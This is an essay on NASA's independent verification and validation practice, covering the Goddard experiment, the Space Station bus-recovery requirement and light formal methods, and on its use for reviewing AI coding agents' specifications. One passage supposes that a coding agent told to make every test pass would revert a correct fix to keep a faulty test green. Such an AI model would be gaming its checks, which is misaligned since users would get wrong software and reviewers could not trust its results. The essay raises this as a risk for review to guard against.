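# Independent verification and validation as a template for reviewing AI agent specifications

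## What independent verification and validation is, and what it would check in an AI agent's specification

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), an organization separate from the developer checks the developer's requirements, design, code and tests. *The Role of Independent V&V In Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996), written from NASA's IV&V facility, describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer hires a second contractor to analyze the first contractor's work while that work is still going on. The second contractor writes none of the software. Its analysts read draft requirements and examine designs, code and test plans. For each problem they find, they file a discrepancy report, a formal record that stays open until someone resolves the problem. The developer still does its own testing.

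NASA and the US military use the practice mainly on software whose failure could kill people or lose a mission. *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page of NASA's software handbook, lists the projects that must have it, including human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and some smaller missions with high-priority payloads. Even on these projects, the reviewers cannot examine everything, so they rank the parts of a system by how much harm a fault would do and how likely a hidden fault is.

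Since 2025, AI coding agents, which plan, write and test software with little human help, have begun to produce specifications in large numbers. They now often draft both the statement of what they will build and its acceptance criteria, the testable conditions that decide whether the work is done. An agent that does the task and proposes its criteria is the working agent, and a separate AI agent that checks those criteria or the output is the reviewer agent. Whether independent verification and validation (IV&V) offers a usable pattern for the reviewer agent depends on what IV&V reviewers did and which parts of the arrangement made them useful.

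### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that both meet the real need. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) describes verification as ensuring that "you built it right" and validation as ensuring that "you built the right thing".

Suppose a pharmacy wants software that reminds customers to reorder their medicine. The specification's only requirement is to send a text message when seven days' supply remains. Testers confirm that a customer who takes one tablet a day from a packet of 30 gets the message at the end of day 23, so the software meets its specification and passes verification. But the pharmacy's deliveries take ten days, so a customer who reorders at once still spends three days without medicine.

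Easterbrook distinguished verification from validation by how each treats the specification. Verification takes the specification as given and checks the software against it, which is fairly objective if the documents are precise. Validation examines whether the specification itself is right, which requires judgment about what people need. He objected to textbooks confining validation to the start and end of a project, because needs change while the software is being built. He also thought the distinction did not matter in practice, because engineers had come to treat the two as one discipline. That is reasonable for a team that does both, but less safe when a reviewer can do one thoroughly and omit the other, which an agent's acceptance criteria make possible.

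Two standards set the current definitions. The general one is IEEE Std 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE approved the current edition, 1012-2024, on 12 November 2024 and published it on 22 August 2025 to replace the 2016 edition (IEEE, 2025). Its stated purpose, which has hardly changed since 1998, is to determine whether an activity's products conform to the activity's requirements and whether the result satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The other is NASA-STD-8739.8, which contains NASA's rules. NASA approved Revision B on 8 September 2022 and posts it as a mandatory standard. A separate directive, NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), requires projects to have IV&V. It expires on 8 March 2027, so a new edition may be close. NASA's manual for its reviewers, the *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), still refers to older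 editions of the IEEE standard, but this matters little because the definitions are so stable.

### The three kinds of independence

Developers and outsiders can both verify and validate. The "independent" in IV&V means that the reviewers are free from the people whose work they check, and engineers divide this independence into three parts. The fullest short account is in a 1993 report by a National Research Council committee on the Space Shuttle's software, written after a dispute over who should review it. The report's chapter *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* calls independence the most misunderstood feature of the practice.

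Technical independence means that the reviewers form their own understanding of the problem, with their own staff and tools. Nobody who worked on development may serve as a reviewer. The committee extended the rule to equipment, because sharing a simulator or compiler can cause both sides to miss the same error. Where a second one is impractical, the reviewers should test the shared one further. In the pharmacy's case, a technically independent reviewer would start with the customer's tablets and the delivery schedule and work out how much notice people need. A reviewer who started with the developer's "seven days" would probably check only the arithmetic.

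Managerial independence means the reviewers decide what to examine, how and when, and report to people outside the development team. The committee wanted findings to reach the developer and the customer's management at the same time. NASA rules out requiring the developer's approval before management can see a finding.

Financial independence means that someone other than the development team controls the reviewers' budget. Otherwise, a development manager who runs short of money can take it from the reviewers or threaten to. The NASA standard doesn't require the reviewers to control the budget themselves, as long as the funding lasts until they finish their analysis.

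A reviewer can have one kind of independence without another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director and to no one in the program. But the program provided part of the office's funding for this work, so the office was not financially independent.

### Four ways to organize the reviewers

The 1993 committee found four forms of IV&V in use, which differ in where the reviewers work and who directs and pays them. The committee used the term "prime integrator" for the body that manages the development of a whole system, including hardware and software. This body may be the customer or a contractor.

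| Form | Position of the reviewers | Independence it keeps | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Outside the developer's company; they report to a part of the customer's organization that has no direct role in the development | Technical, managerial and financial | No speed or familiarity; the gain is full separation |
| Modified | In a separate company, but under the same prime integrator as the developer | Some technical and managerial, through separate contracts; not financial | One body can direct development and review across a large system |
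| Internal | In the developer's company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial; not financial | Reviewers who know the system already, so less time to learn it and lower cost |
| Embedded | In the developer's company, at the same level of management as the developers | None, strictly speaking | Quicker feedback, because reviewers attend the developers' own meetings |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another reviewing it. The Shuttle program combined the modified form, carried out by outside contractors, with the internal form, carried out by each developer's own reviewers.

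Moving reviewers closer to the developer gains speed or familiarity but loses some protection. Air Force representatives told the committee that findings take longer to reach developers when reviewers are farther from the daily work. Internal reviewers share their company's habits, so they are prone to miss whatever everyone there leaves out, and colleagues may press them to report late. Embedded reviewers use the developers' own checklists and procedures. The committee thought they risked "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions", with only their own diligence and integrity to prevent it. The chapter bases these trade-offs on the Air Force's experience and the committee's judgment rather than on measurements, which is a reason to look at programs that collected data.

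### What can be wrong with a requirement

A requirement error is a fault in the statement of what the software must do. NASA's reviewers have to confirm that requirements are correct, consistent, complete, accurate, readable, traceable and testable, and Easterbrook gave a similar list of six checks. A requirement that fails one of these checks contains a recognizable kind of error. In the pharmacy's specification the errors might look like this:

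- Ambiguous: "Send the reminder a week before the medicine runs out" could refer to the last tablet or to the expiry date on the prescription.
- Contradictory: one line requires a text message to every customer, and another forbids text messages to customers who have not agreed to them.
- Missing: no line covers a customer whose phone number has stopped working.
- Untestable: "Reminders must be helpful."
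- Wrong: "Send the reminder when seven days' supply remains", although deliveries take ten days.
- Untraceable: "Offer each customer a discount on vitamins", which nobody at the pharmacy requested.

A careful reader can find the ambiguous, contradictory and untestable lines in the text alone. The missing, wrong and untraceable ones are harder to find because the reader has to check the specification against the original request or the delivery schedule, or ask the customers. NASA's technical framework allows for this by having reviewers write down their own understanding of the system, its goals and the conditions it will work in, keep that account up to date, and relate each document they examine to what the customer needs.

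NASA also requires reviewers to judge requirements as a set, because two requirements can contradict each other even when each looks sound by itself. Throughout the review, they must ask whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. By asking the third question, a reviewer would find the dead phone number, which someone checking only the lines already in the specification would miss.

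### When the working agent writes the specification

In spec-driven development, a written specification directs a coding agent. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them first added in 2025 or later. Developers or agents write these files, usually in plain English, and agents then use them to plan, implement and verify. GitHub, Amazon and Fission AI each supply a tool for this.

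In the workflow considered here, a person gives a short request and the working agent expands it into a specification with acceptance criteria. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes people reviewing and refining the draft before the same agent, or another one, implements it. The finished work is then judged against the criteria. Specifications used to take so much work that most projects didn't write one first. An agent can now draft one in minutes, in conversation with the person who wants the work done, but reading the draft critically has not become similarly easier. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and analyzed online discussions, and found reports of more reliable agents but also of more planning and review overhead.

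The draft will contain decisions that the person never made. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database query that someone wants to be "fast". A human colleague would probably ask how fast, under what workload, and how anyone will check the result. A coding agent may assume the answers and return code that appears to meet the request. One developer told the researchers that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Another said their team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. NASA's standard similarly uses "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. Once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent.

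Claudino and colleagues also looked at whether better specifications go with better software. They scored the specifications and plans in 114 open-source repositories on ten dimensions of quality. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of all recorded code changes in the top third, against 20.4% in the bottom third. The better-scoring projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3, so larger and more organized teams may account for much of the gap. Results for the density of bugs were mixed, and the researchers treat the associations as hypotheses to test. The ten dimensions include clarity, consistency, completeness and testability, but none measures whether a requirement is right about its users, so the pharmacy's seven-day line could earn a high score.

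The same line shows why an error in the criteria survives every later test. A pharmacist asks an agent to remind customers before their medicine runs out. The request doesn't say how long before, so the working agent proposes that a customer receive a message when seven days' supply remains. It then writes a test in which a customer has 30 tablets and takes one a day, and the message must arrive on day 23 and not before. It adds tests for packets of 90, for two tablets a day, and for a hundred thousand customers at once. The code passes them all. A reviewer agent that receives only the criteria and the code reports, accurately, that they match. Delivery takes ten days, so the reminder comes too late, but none of these checks can detect that because they only compare the code with the criterion, and neither includes the delivery time.

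The tests can even keep the mistake in place. If a programmer who knows about the deliveries changes the notice period to twelve days, the message goes out on day 18 and the old test fails. An agent told to make every test pass may well change the code back.

Current terminology makes the gap easy to overlook. Under validation, *Spec-Driven Development* lists automated tests, scenarios run against the implementation, a review of nonfunctional requirements and, "where appropriate", acceptance testing by the people concerned. Most of that list is verification by the IEEE's definitions, and a team could complete it without anyone mentioning deliveries. How far the error spreads depends on how much authority the specification has. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) distinguishes spec-first development, in which the code may drift from the specification after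 the first version, from spec-anchored development, in which tests keep the two aligned. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification and the agent generates the code from it, so every new version of the pharmacy's program would give seven days' notice again.

Under NASA's procedure, the project manager, who accepts the finished software and usually represents the customer, must define the acceptance criteria, and assurance staff assess them. The IV&V reviewers then check that the test plans contain objective criteria for normal and abnormal conditions, and that the results meet them. A working AI agent, by contrast, proposes the criteria for judging its own work. A person who reads the draft closely before approving it restores some of the separation between doing the work and setting the criteria. Having the agent reread its own criteria does not. The 1993 committee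 counted developers' checks of their own work as verification and validation, but excluded them from IV&V.

A reviewer who followed NASA's practice would try to trace "seven days" back to the pharmacist's request, find no source for the number, and ask where it came from. Correcting the error at that stage means changing one line. Older programs provide some evidence on whether independent reviewers catch errors of this kind. Their records also show what else reviewers catch, what they cost, and how their independence weakens when budgets and schedules tighten. The same questions arise in recent cases with AI agents, including two experiments from 2026 that adapt the three kinds of independence to reviewer agents.

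## The Goddard experiment: two projects with independent reviewers and two without

In October 1979, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center started two software projects with independent reviewers, to compare them with two similar projects it had started in 1978 without independent reviewers. Jerry Page (1981), in *Methodology Evaluation*, reported that far fewer requirement errors were found after coding began in the reviewed projects. But their software had no fewer errors in operation and cost about 85 percent more to produce.

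Page worked for Computer Sciences Corporation, the contractor that developed the software and supplied the reviewers. The data came from Goddard's Software Engineering Laboratory, where the company, NASA and the University of Maryland measured how well development methods worked on real projects. The laboratory had monitored 34 projects by then, according to NASA's *Proceedings of the Sixth Annual Software Engineering Workshop* (1981).

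### What Goddard hoped to gain

All four projects produced ground software for operating satellites, most of it in FORTRAN. A typical project of this kind took eight staff-years over nearly 16 months and produced 57,000 lines of new code. Work usually peaked at the start of acceptance testing, the last tests before the software went into operation, and much of that late work was correcting errors.

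Engineers commonly assumed that the cost of correcting an error roughly doubles with each phase it survives, so a requirement error would cost 16 to 32 times as much to correct in operation as at the start. Page illustrated the possible savings with round numbers. System and acceptance testing took about 30 percent of the budget. If half of that went to correcting errors, and developers could correct the same errors during coding at half the cost, a project would save 7.5 percent of its development cost.

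The reviewers' job was to find errors that early. The team averaged 1.1 full-time people, with a peak of three, and its work added 16 to 18 percent to the development effort. The reviewers checked the requirements and the design, ran their own system tests, and compared the finished product with its requirements. They were told to report every problem they found but not to fix any. Their experience was similar to the developers'. They came from a different part of the same company, so they were closest to the internal form of IV&V in the 1993 committee's scheme.

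The two earlier projects also had some independent checking. In all four projects, a separate team ran the acceptance tests, and the developers read code as standard practice. Page therefore measured what an additional team of reviewers contributed, rather than the value of independent checking as a whole.

### The seven measures

Page defined success for each measure. The results below list the two reviewed projects first, then the two earlier ones where Page gave figures for them.

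| Measure | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement errors, as a share of all recorded errors | Down by half | Down by 84 to 90 percent |
| Design errors involving several components, as a share of all design errors | Down by half | 26 and 23 percent, against 23 and 18 percent |
| Relative cost of correcting an error found after acceptance testing began | Down by 20 to 25 percent | 2.88 and 2.76, against 2.78 and 2.76 |
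| System and acceptance testing, as a share of development cost | Below the earlier projects, and ideally below the average of 29 percent | 26.6 and 31.1 percent, both below the earlier projects |
| Errors found after acceptance testing began, as a share of all errors | Down by half | 15.6 and 17.5 percent, against 18.2 and 23.0 percent |
| Errors per thousand lines of code in operation | Below the average of 0.5 to 0.6 | Both above the average |
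| Developers' effort per thousand lines of code | No more than the average of 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

Page scored the requirement errors as a plus, the next five measures as zeros, and the cost as a double minus. NASA's catalogue entry for *Methodology evaluation* makes the results look better, because it lists a decrease in testing costs and an increase in early discovery but omits that Page called both changes small.

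Two of the zeros are weak evidence, because the share of complex design errors would not have changed if the reviewers had removed half of the simple errors and half of the complex ones.

The measure of correction effort is worse, because it can rise when reviewers succeed. Page divided the late errors' share of correction effort by their share of all errors. Suppose developers find 80 of a project's 100 errors early and correct each in an hour, then find the other 20 late and spend five hours on each. The late errors take 100 of the 180 hours, or 56 percent, and 56 divided by 20 is 2.8. If reviewers catch ten of the late errors early, correction takes only 140 hours, but the ten remaining late errors account for 36 percent of that time, and the measure rises to 3.6. Page's figures do imply a modest gain. Late errors took about 45 and 48 percent of the correction effort in the reviewed projects,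 against 51 and 63 percent in the earlier, unreviewed ones.

The result for errors in operation is more robust. When Page collected the data, the reviewed projects had been in operation for five and six months, and the earlier ones for 25 and 14 months. There had been less time to find errors in the reviewed projects, yet their error rates were already above average. For one project of each kind, Page's figures imply about 0.9 errors per thousand lines with reviewers and 0.3 without.

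### How early detection shows up as a fall in errors

The laboratory tied its error reports to executable code, so developers and reviewers filed them only from the start of coding to the end of acceptance testing. Maintenance staff reported later errors in a slightly different form. If a reviewer noticed an ambiguous requirement during design and someone clarified it, the error never entered the data.

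The data count only requirement errors found after coding starts, so two projects with the same number of errors can have different totals. If a project without reviewers has 20 errors and the developers find five during design and 15 after coding starts, the data contain 15. If a project with reviewers also has 20 errors but 18 are found during design, the data contain two, which is 87 percent fewer. Page expected a pattern like this because he thought reviewers would find errors sooner without changing the number of errors people made.

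The fall of 84 to 90 percent is therefore indirect evidence, since the laboratory had no formal count of errors found during design. But other observations support Page's interpretation. Very few requirements remained unspecified late in the reviewed projects, and the earlier projects had at least twice as many requirement errors in operation. A rise in other kinds of error could also have reduced the share of requirement errors, but not by nearly enough to explain the fall. One reviewed project had about a third more errors per thousand lines than one of the earlier projects, which by itself would lower the share by about a quarter. Page also reported that the number of requirement errors fell, not only their share.

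He described the errors as ambiguities and misinterpretations, and did not separately count requirements that were clear but wrong, such as the pharmacy's seven days' notice. The result therefore supports having someone check an agent's acceptance criteria for vague and missing conditions before coding begins. It is much weaker evidence that a reviewer would notice a precise criterion that doesn't meet the real need.

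### What late correction cost

The laboratory's data also provide a check on the assumption that the cost of correcting an error doubles with each phase. The table shows the average effort to correct an error in each phase, relative to the average for all errors in the same project, which is set to 1.

| Phase of discovery | Earlier project 1 | Earlier project 2 | Reviewed project 1 | Reviewed project 2 |
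|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and unit testing | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| System testing | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Acceptance testing | 2.31 | 2.23 | 2.31 | 2.26 |
| Maintenance and operation | 4.85 | 4.53 | 4.09 | 3.54 |

The effort per error rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 at each step, roughly doubling. An error found in operation took 7 to 10 times as much effort as one found during coding. Page also calculated that an error found at any point after acceptance testing began took 4.4 to 4.9 times as much effort as one found at any point before. The second earlier project's figures give a ratio of nearly 6.

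These are averages over different errors. The errors that survive into operation may be harder to correct, so the table doesn't prove that finding the same error sooner would have saved the whole difference. The table also doesn't track requirement errors from the phase in which they arose, so it doesn't test the range of 16 to 32 times.

Correcting errors found in operation took relatively less effort in the reviewed projects than in the earlier ones. Page attributed this mainly to fewer requirement errors at that stage. This is the clearest sign in the data that the reviewers' early work on requirements saved effort later, but the saving was small because only 5 to 7 percent of the reviewed projects' errors were found in operation.

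### Why better requirements did not produce better or cheaper software

Requirement errors may have been too rare to affect the total much. At the same workshop, Dave Weiss of the Naval Research Laboratory reported that requirements problems caused only about 2 to 5 percent of errors in several projects at the laboratory and at Goddard. If the share was 5 percent in Page's earlier projects, removing nine-tenths of the requirement errors would eliminate four or five of every hundred errors. Weiss counted errors only from the end of unit testing, so his percentages may not be directly comparable to those for Page's projects.

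The reviewers did less about the other errors. According to NASA's summary of the discussion, they generally checked finished code while the developers wrote more. There were few reviewers for the amount of code, so they concentrated on testing and left code reading to the developers. Page found testing the most cost-effective part of the review. But in a later controlled experiment at the laboratory, code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost (Morusiewicz and Valett, 1993, *Annotated Bibliography of Software Engineering Laboratory Literature*).

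The reviewers and developers also found some of the same errors, though nobody had calculated how many. In some instances developers relied on the reviewers to find their errors, so review replaced some of the developers' own checking instead of adding to it. A person who approves an agent's criteria less carefully because a reviewer agent has already read them would lose some of the benefit of review in the same way.

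The expected cost of independent review exceeded the most it could save. Page expected a review team to cost about 15 percent of the development effort, and estimated that dealing with it would cost the developers another 10 percent. Earlier correction might save 7.5 percent. Maintenance in this environment cost only about 15 percent as much as development, so even if review had eliminated it, the total saving would have been 22.5 percent. Page noted that maintenance of longer-lived systems elsewhere usually costs 30 to 100 percent as much as development, which leaves far more to save.

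The developers needed 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, about 30 percent above the average. Page blamed their dealings with the reviewers "and some other problems" without saying how much each contributed. The increase of 0.5 staff-months is larger than the reviewers' own effort, which was about 0.4. If review caused most of the increase, using a reviewer agent that costs almost nothing to run would save only the reviewers' effort, the smaller of the two, because someone would still have to answer the agent's findings.

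The 85 percent figure is also partly due to comparison with earlier projects that took less effort than average. Developers and reviewers together used about 2.6 staff-months per thousand lines. If that is 85 percent more than the earlier projects used, those projects used about 1.4, well below the average of 1.7. The reviewed projects used roughly 50 percent more than the average.

### How much four projects can show

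Nobody assigned the projects to the two groups at random, and two projects in each group are too few for chance differences to even out. The developers used similar methods on all four projects, but differences between the people could still matter a great deal. Frank McGarry of Goddard reported that, across 46 of the laboratory's projects, programmers' ability and experience had the greatest influence on productivity (NASA, *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Software Engineering Workshop*, 1982). The two groups may have had similar average experience but different ability.

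In a later and stronger comparison, in 1987, three of the laboratory's researchers applied a statistical model to 22 carefully matched projects to estimate the effects of several software technologies. Four projects are too few for that kind of analysis. Morusiewicz and Valett report that limited use of the technologies was associated with about 30 percent better reliability and had no direct effect on productivity. NASA also funded a separate two-team study, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), to test the claimed benefits of IV&V.

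This was also Goddard's first use of the method. Page admitted to many mistakes and said that, in the laboratory's experience, people get the most from a new method around the third attempt, when they have adjusted their expectations and know what suits their environment. One of the reviewers, Milt Phenneger, suggested planning the software releases to suit independent testing. Page replied that the experiment was meant to assess review without disturbing the existing process. That choice made the comparison cleaner but may have limited how useful the reviewers could be.

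The developers also had to share their computers with satellite operations, which had priority, and the machines typically failed every six to eight hours. Developers lost an estimated 20 to 40 percent of their scheduled sessions to hardware failures and launch delays. The reviewers needed the same machines for their own tests.

The developers were already at odds with the requirements analysts, the acceptance testers, the computer operators and the customer. The reviewers came into conflict with all of these groups and with the developers. The customer's manager, who oversaw both teams, had twice as many complaints and scheduling conflicts to settle. Page called the experiment "a management headache". An unknown part of the extra cost therefore came from adding another team to a crowded workplace where people were already in conflict. Faster computers would reduce the waiting, but probably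 not the disputes over findings.

### The size at which review should pay

Page nevertheless believed that review would become cost-effective for projects of 10 to 12 staff-years and would save money on larger ones. For flight software, which needs to be more reliable, he put the threshold at 5 to 6 staff-years. In both cases he thought a review effort of about 15 percent of the development effort would be enough.

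The reasoning is plausible, since errors matter more when a system is larger or harder to repair. But the thresholds are Page's judgment. He did not compare reviewed projects of different sizes, and none of the four was flight software. A threshold in staff-years also means little for an AI agent that can write and test a program in hours. It would be better to compare the cost of a late error with the cost of review.

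The laboratory's later publications on the experiment are more cautious about project size. Page, McGarry and David Card concluded in *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* (1984) that the method had neither helped the process nor improved the product "in these cases". In their longer report of June 1985, which Morusiewicz and Valett summarize, they found it appropriate for "very large projects" and for those with high reliability requirements. Both publications describe the same experiment, so they add no independent support for Page's view.

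In 1992 the laboratory merged system testing and acceptance testing into a single phase of functional testing and gave it to an independent team, according to Waligora and Coon's *Improving the Software Testing Process in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory*. The developers stopped running their own functional system tests. The reviewed projects of 1979 had paid for system tests by both the developers and the reviewers, and a third team then ran acceptance tests.

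## How reviewers found contradictions in a Space Station requirement

Easterbrook described in detail how reviewers found contradictions in a requirement for the International Space Station. The requirement, a few paragraphs of English, specified how the station should recover from errors on its main communications bus, the shared line over which a computer exchanges messages with other equipment.

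Several contractors were then writing the station's software, an estimated 1.1 million lines of code for more than 45 flight computers. Another company, Intermetrics, did the independent review. Researchers at NASA's IV&V facility worked with the Intermetrics team on the bus requirements (Easterbrook and Callahan, 1997, *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications*).

Fault protection software runs only when something has already failed, so an error in it can make a failure worse. On the first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, this software shut down two healthy computers after an arithmetic error in a non-critical function. Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues give this example in *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*.

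### The requirement

The computer that controls the bus checks for failed messages. When errors occur in two consecutive processing frames (short cycles of work), it may take one of six actions: switch to the other bus, reset the communications channel, reset the interface card, switch one device to its backup, hand over to a backup controller, or switch every device to its backup. The specification had a paragraph for each action.

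The paragraph on resetting the channel was a single sentence of more than 100 words. In simpler terms, it required the computer to reset the channel after the second error and then suspend error recovery until the channel was working again. The length of this pause was still "TBD", somewhere between 6 and 12 seconds. The rule applied only if:

- the computer had permission to reset the channel;
- it had not switched buses in "the major (10-second) frame"; and
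- either it had no permission to switch buses, or it had switched them in "the last major frame".

The reviewers first took "the major frame" and "the last major frame" to mean the same ten-second period. On that reading, the second alternative could never apply, because the computer would need to have both switched and not switched buses in that period. The requirement's writers meant the current frame in one place and the previous frame in the other.

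### The conditions as a logic table

Sentences that mix "and" with "or" are hard to interpret because English has no fixed rule for which words to group together. The reviewers therefore rewrote each paragraph as a logic table. The table below is simplified from Easterbrook and Callahan's and covers only the first two actions. Each column lists conditions that together require the action at the top, and a dash means the condition makes no difference. Resetting the channel takes two columns because the requirement for it contains "either ... or".

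| Condition | Switch buses | Reset the channel (1) | Reset the channel (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors have occurred in two consecutive processing frames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The computer has switched buses in the current ten-second frame | No | No | No |
| The computer switched buses in the previous ten-second frame | – | – | Yes |
| The computer has permission to switch buses | – | No | – |
| The computer has permission to reset the channel | – | Yes | Yes |

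Suppose the computer switches buses eight seconds into one frame, and errors are still occurring three seconds into the next. It has not switched buses in the current frame, so the first column applies and it must switch, which would return it to the bus it has just left. But it did switch buses in the previous frame, so if it has permission to reset the channel, the last column also applies and it must reset the channel instead. The rules conflict again when the computer has no permission to switch buses. The middle column requires it to reset the channel, but the first column has no condition about permission, so it still requires a switch.

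The people who wrote the requirement intended the computer to try the other bus first, then reset the channel if switching was impossible or had not helped, and so on through the more drastic actions. A flowchart beside the text showed this order, but it was guidance rather than a requirement. The writers tried to put the order into the text by giving each rule conditions that would hold only after the earlier actions had failed, but they left out some of these conditions.

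Numbering the two rules in the table would not have been enough to correct them. Every situation that requires a channel reset also matches the first column, so a program that applied the first matching rule would switch buses and never reset the channel. The first column needs two more entries, stating that the computer has permission to switch buses and that it did not switch them in the previous frame, so that no situation matches both rules.

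The full table had 17 rows and eleven yes-or-no conditions, which allow up to 2,048 combinations. The researchers entered it in SCR*, a Naval Research Laboratory tool that checks for overlaps and gaps. An overlap is a combination of conditions for which the rules require different actions, and the tool produces an example of each one. A gap is a combination for which the rules require no action. The researchers had earlier abandoned a theorem prover because finding out why a proof had failed took too long.

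Easterbrook and Callahan report that every pair of rows overlaps, but the table they printed has fewer overlaps. In the table, the conditions for switching buses and resetting the channel overlap with each other and with those for all four later actions, but the conditions for the later four exclude one another. This suggests that whoever wrote the requirement defined the conditions for the drastic actions more carefully than those for the first two.

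### Six checks, and how much of them a tool can do

Looking for overlaps was part of a broader review. Easterbrook listed six properties that the reviewers might examine, and a reviewer of an AI agent's acceptance criteria could examine the same six.

| Check | Question about the bus rules | What a tool can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Does the text have only one meaning? | Flag long or vague sentences |
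| Consistency | Can two rules require different actions at once? | Find every overlap, once someone has written the rules as a table |
| Traceability | Does each rule follow from a higher-level requirement, and lead to a part of the design and a test? | Find missing links |
| Validity | Are these the right responses to the failures that can occur? | Test a property that someone has chosen and stated precisely |
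| Completeness | Do the rules cover every failure, and give every condition needed to choose an action? | Find combinations of the listed conditions that have no action |
| Testability | Can someone determine whether the finished software obeys the rule? | Flag undecided values such as "TBD" |

A tool can check only consistency and part of completeness, and only after a person has translated the text. It can search all combinations of the conditions in the table, but it cannot add a type of failure that everyone forgot. To judge validity, the reviewers needed an engineering analysis of how the bus could fail and what each failure would do. Traceability also requires judgment, because a link to a higher-level requirement doesn't prove that the rule follows from it.

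Within those limits, tools can do better than people. In *Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer (1996) applied a checker of the same kind to the requirements for the flight software of the Navy's A-7 aircraft. A team of computer scientists and a team of the engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed the document carefully. The checker found many significant errors that both teams had missed. In one analysis, it compared 4,319 pairs of conditions and found an event that could send the navigation system into either of two modes. Heitmeyer did not blame the reviewers, given the size of the document, and thought people were still essential for working out the requirements and correcting the errors.

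The Space Station reviewers never finished the most important check, comparing the rules with the failure analysis, because they learned that the developers were substantially rewriting the section and decided to wait. The case therefore shows how reviewers can find ambiguous and contradictory requirements. As at Goddard, it is unknown whether they would have noticed a rule that was clear but wrong.

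### Why the reviewers built their own model

The reviewers built their own model of how the bus fails instead of asking for the developers' model, confirming that it was sound, and comparing the text with it. They did this partly because they had difficulty obtaining the developers' model and partly because working from the text made them less likely to repeat the developers' assumptions. Building their own model is an example of technical independence, and it also gave them an understanding of the rules that they had not gained from reading alone.

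Translating the text into tables was itself unreliable. Easterbrook and Callahan gave the paragraph on switching every device to its backup to four people who had experience with such tables, two of them experts on the system. Each person produced a different table. The tables differed in how many conditions they included and which combinations required the action. The researchers compared them, discussed each difference, and settled on a fifth version that matched none of the four.

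Comparing separate translations revealed more disagreements than the researchers' earlier attempts to write one together. AI reviewer agents could easily use the same method, with each agent restating a criterion independently and a person reviewing the differences. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the criterion is clear, because agents based on the same model may misread a sentence in the same way.

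The reviewers reported the errors and recommended that the developers also use tables, but they did not supply their own tables to replace the text. Easterbrook reasoned that doing so could draw them into development. If their table became the specification, they would next be reviewing their own work. The drawback is that somebody has to update two versions of the same requirements and make sure that they still agree. A reviewer agent that rewrites a faulty criterion would save that effort, but another reviewer would then need to check the new wording.

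The developers at first rejected the tables because rewriting everything would take too much time and money. They later used tables occasionally, mainly where readers had complained. The new bus section did not use tables, but it was much clearer. It dropped several failure modes and at least half of the conditions, and its rules no longer overlapped. Easterbrook and Callahan credit the reviewers with part of this improvement.

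### What the methods found and what they cost

The work on the bus rules used light formal methods, in which analysts translate only a critical part of a specification into a precise notation and test only the properties that worry them. Easterbrook and colleagues compared three such studies, the third of which concerned Cassini, a space probe bound for Saturn.

| Requirements | Length | Effort | Findings |
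|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station, general approach to recovering from faults | 18 pages | About 2 person-months | 15 issues, 3 of them rated "high-major" |
| Space Station, communications bus | 15 pages | About 1.5 person-months | 4 major problems and some inconsistent terms |
| Cassini, fault protection | 85 pages | About 12 person-months | 37 issues |

Each person-month of work covered seven to ten pages. Learning to use a theorem prover took the most effort on Cassini, so a more experienced team might have been faster. Even so, nobody could have analyzed all the station's requirements at that rate.

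The four major problems with the bus rules were the ambiguous sentences, the missing check of permission to switch buses, the incomplete ordering, and a timing error. Several rules depended on whether the computer had tried a recovery action "in the previous processing frame". But the computer waited for each action to take effect, and acted again only after errors in two more consecutive frames. By then the earlier action was always more than one frame old, so the answer was always no.

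The researchers found the timing error with a model checker, a program that explores the sequences of events a system could go through. Preparing the model took two days. They thought reviewers would probably not have found the more serious problems at this stage without formal methods. This claim is convincing for the timing error but less so for the ordering problem, which the review team had already noticed and reported. In their 1997 account, Easterbrook and Callahan said the consistency tool had added nothing useful, because writing the tables had already exposed the problem.

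The Cassini count needs similar care because only one of the 37 issues was a logical error. In that error, more urgent requests could keep a less urgent one waiting forever, and a reader had spotted it before the theorem prover confirmed it. Eleven issues were correct assumptions that nobody had written down, and six were imprecise terms. Ten were missing instructions for unusual or borderline cases, such as several monitors of equal priority detecting faults at once. Nine were inconsistencies or broken links between documents.

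Some of the issues the outsiders raised in the three studies were misunderstandings. The people who wrote the requirements had to separate these from the real errors, and they needed detailed knowledge of the spacecraft to judge whether an unlikely case was worth covering. Experts on the system would have raised fewer false alarms, but they would also have been more likely to share the writers' assumptions.

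Easterbrook and colleagues judged all three studies cost-effective but did not analyze costs and benefits in detail. They had no comparison group, and nobody knows how many errors the methods missed. Other studies also found errors with these tools. Schneider, Easterbrook and colleagues found one incorrect requirement and two missing or ambiguous ones for a spacecraft controller (*Validating Requirements for Fault Tolerant Systems Using Model Checking*, 1997). Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer list further uses in *Model Checking Complete Requirements Specifications Using Abstraction* (1999). In one, engineers at Rockwell-Collins found 24 errors in the specification of an example flight guidance system. These reports show that the tools can find real errors, but not how often they do, because the reports cover only successful projects.

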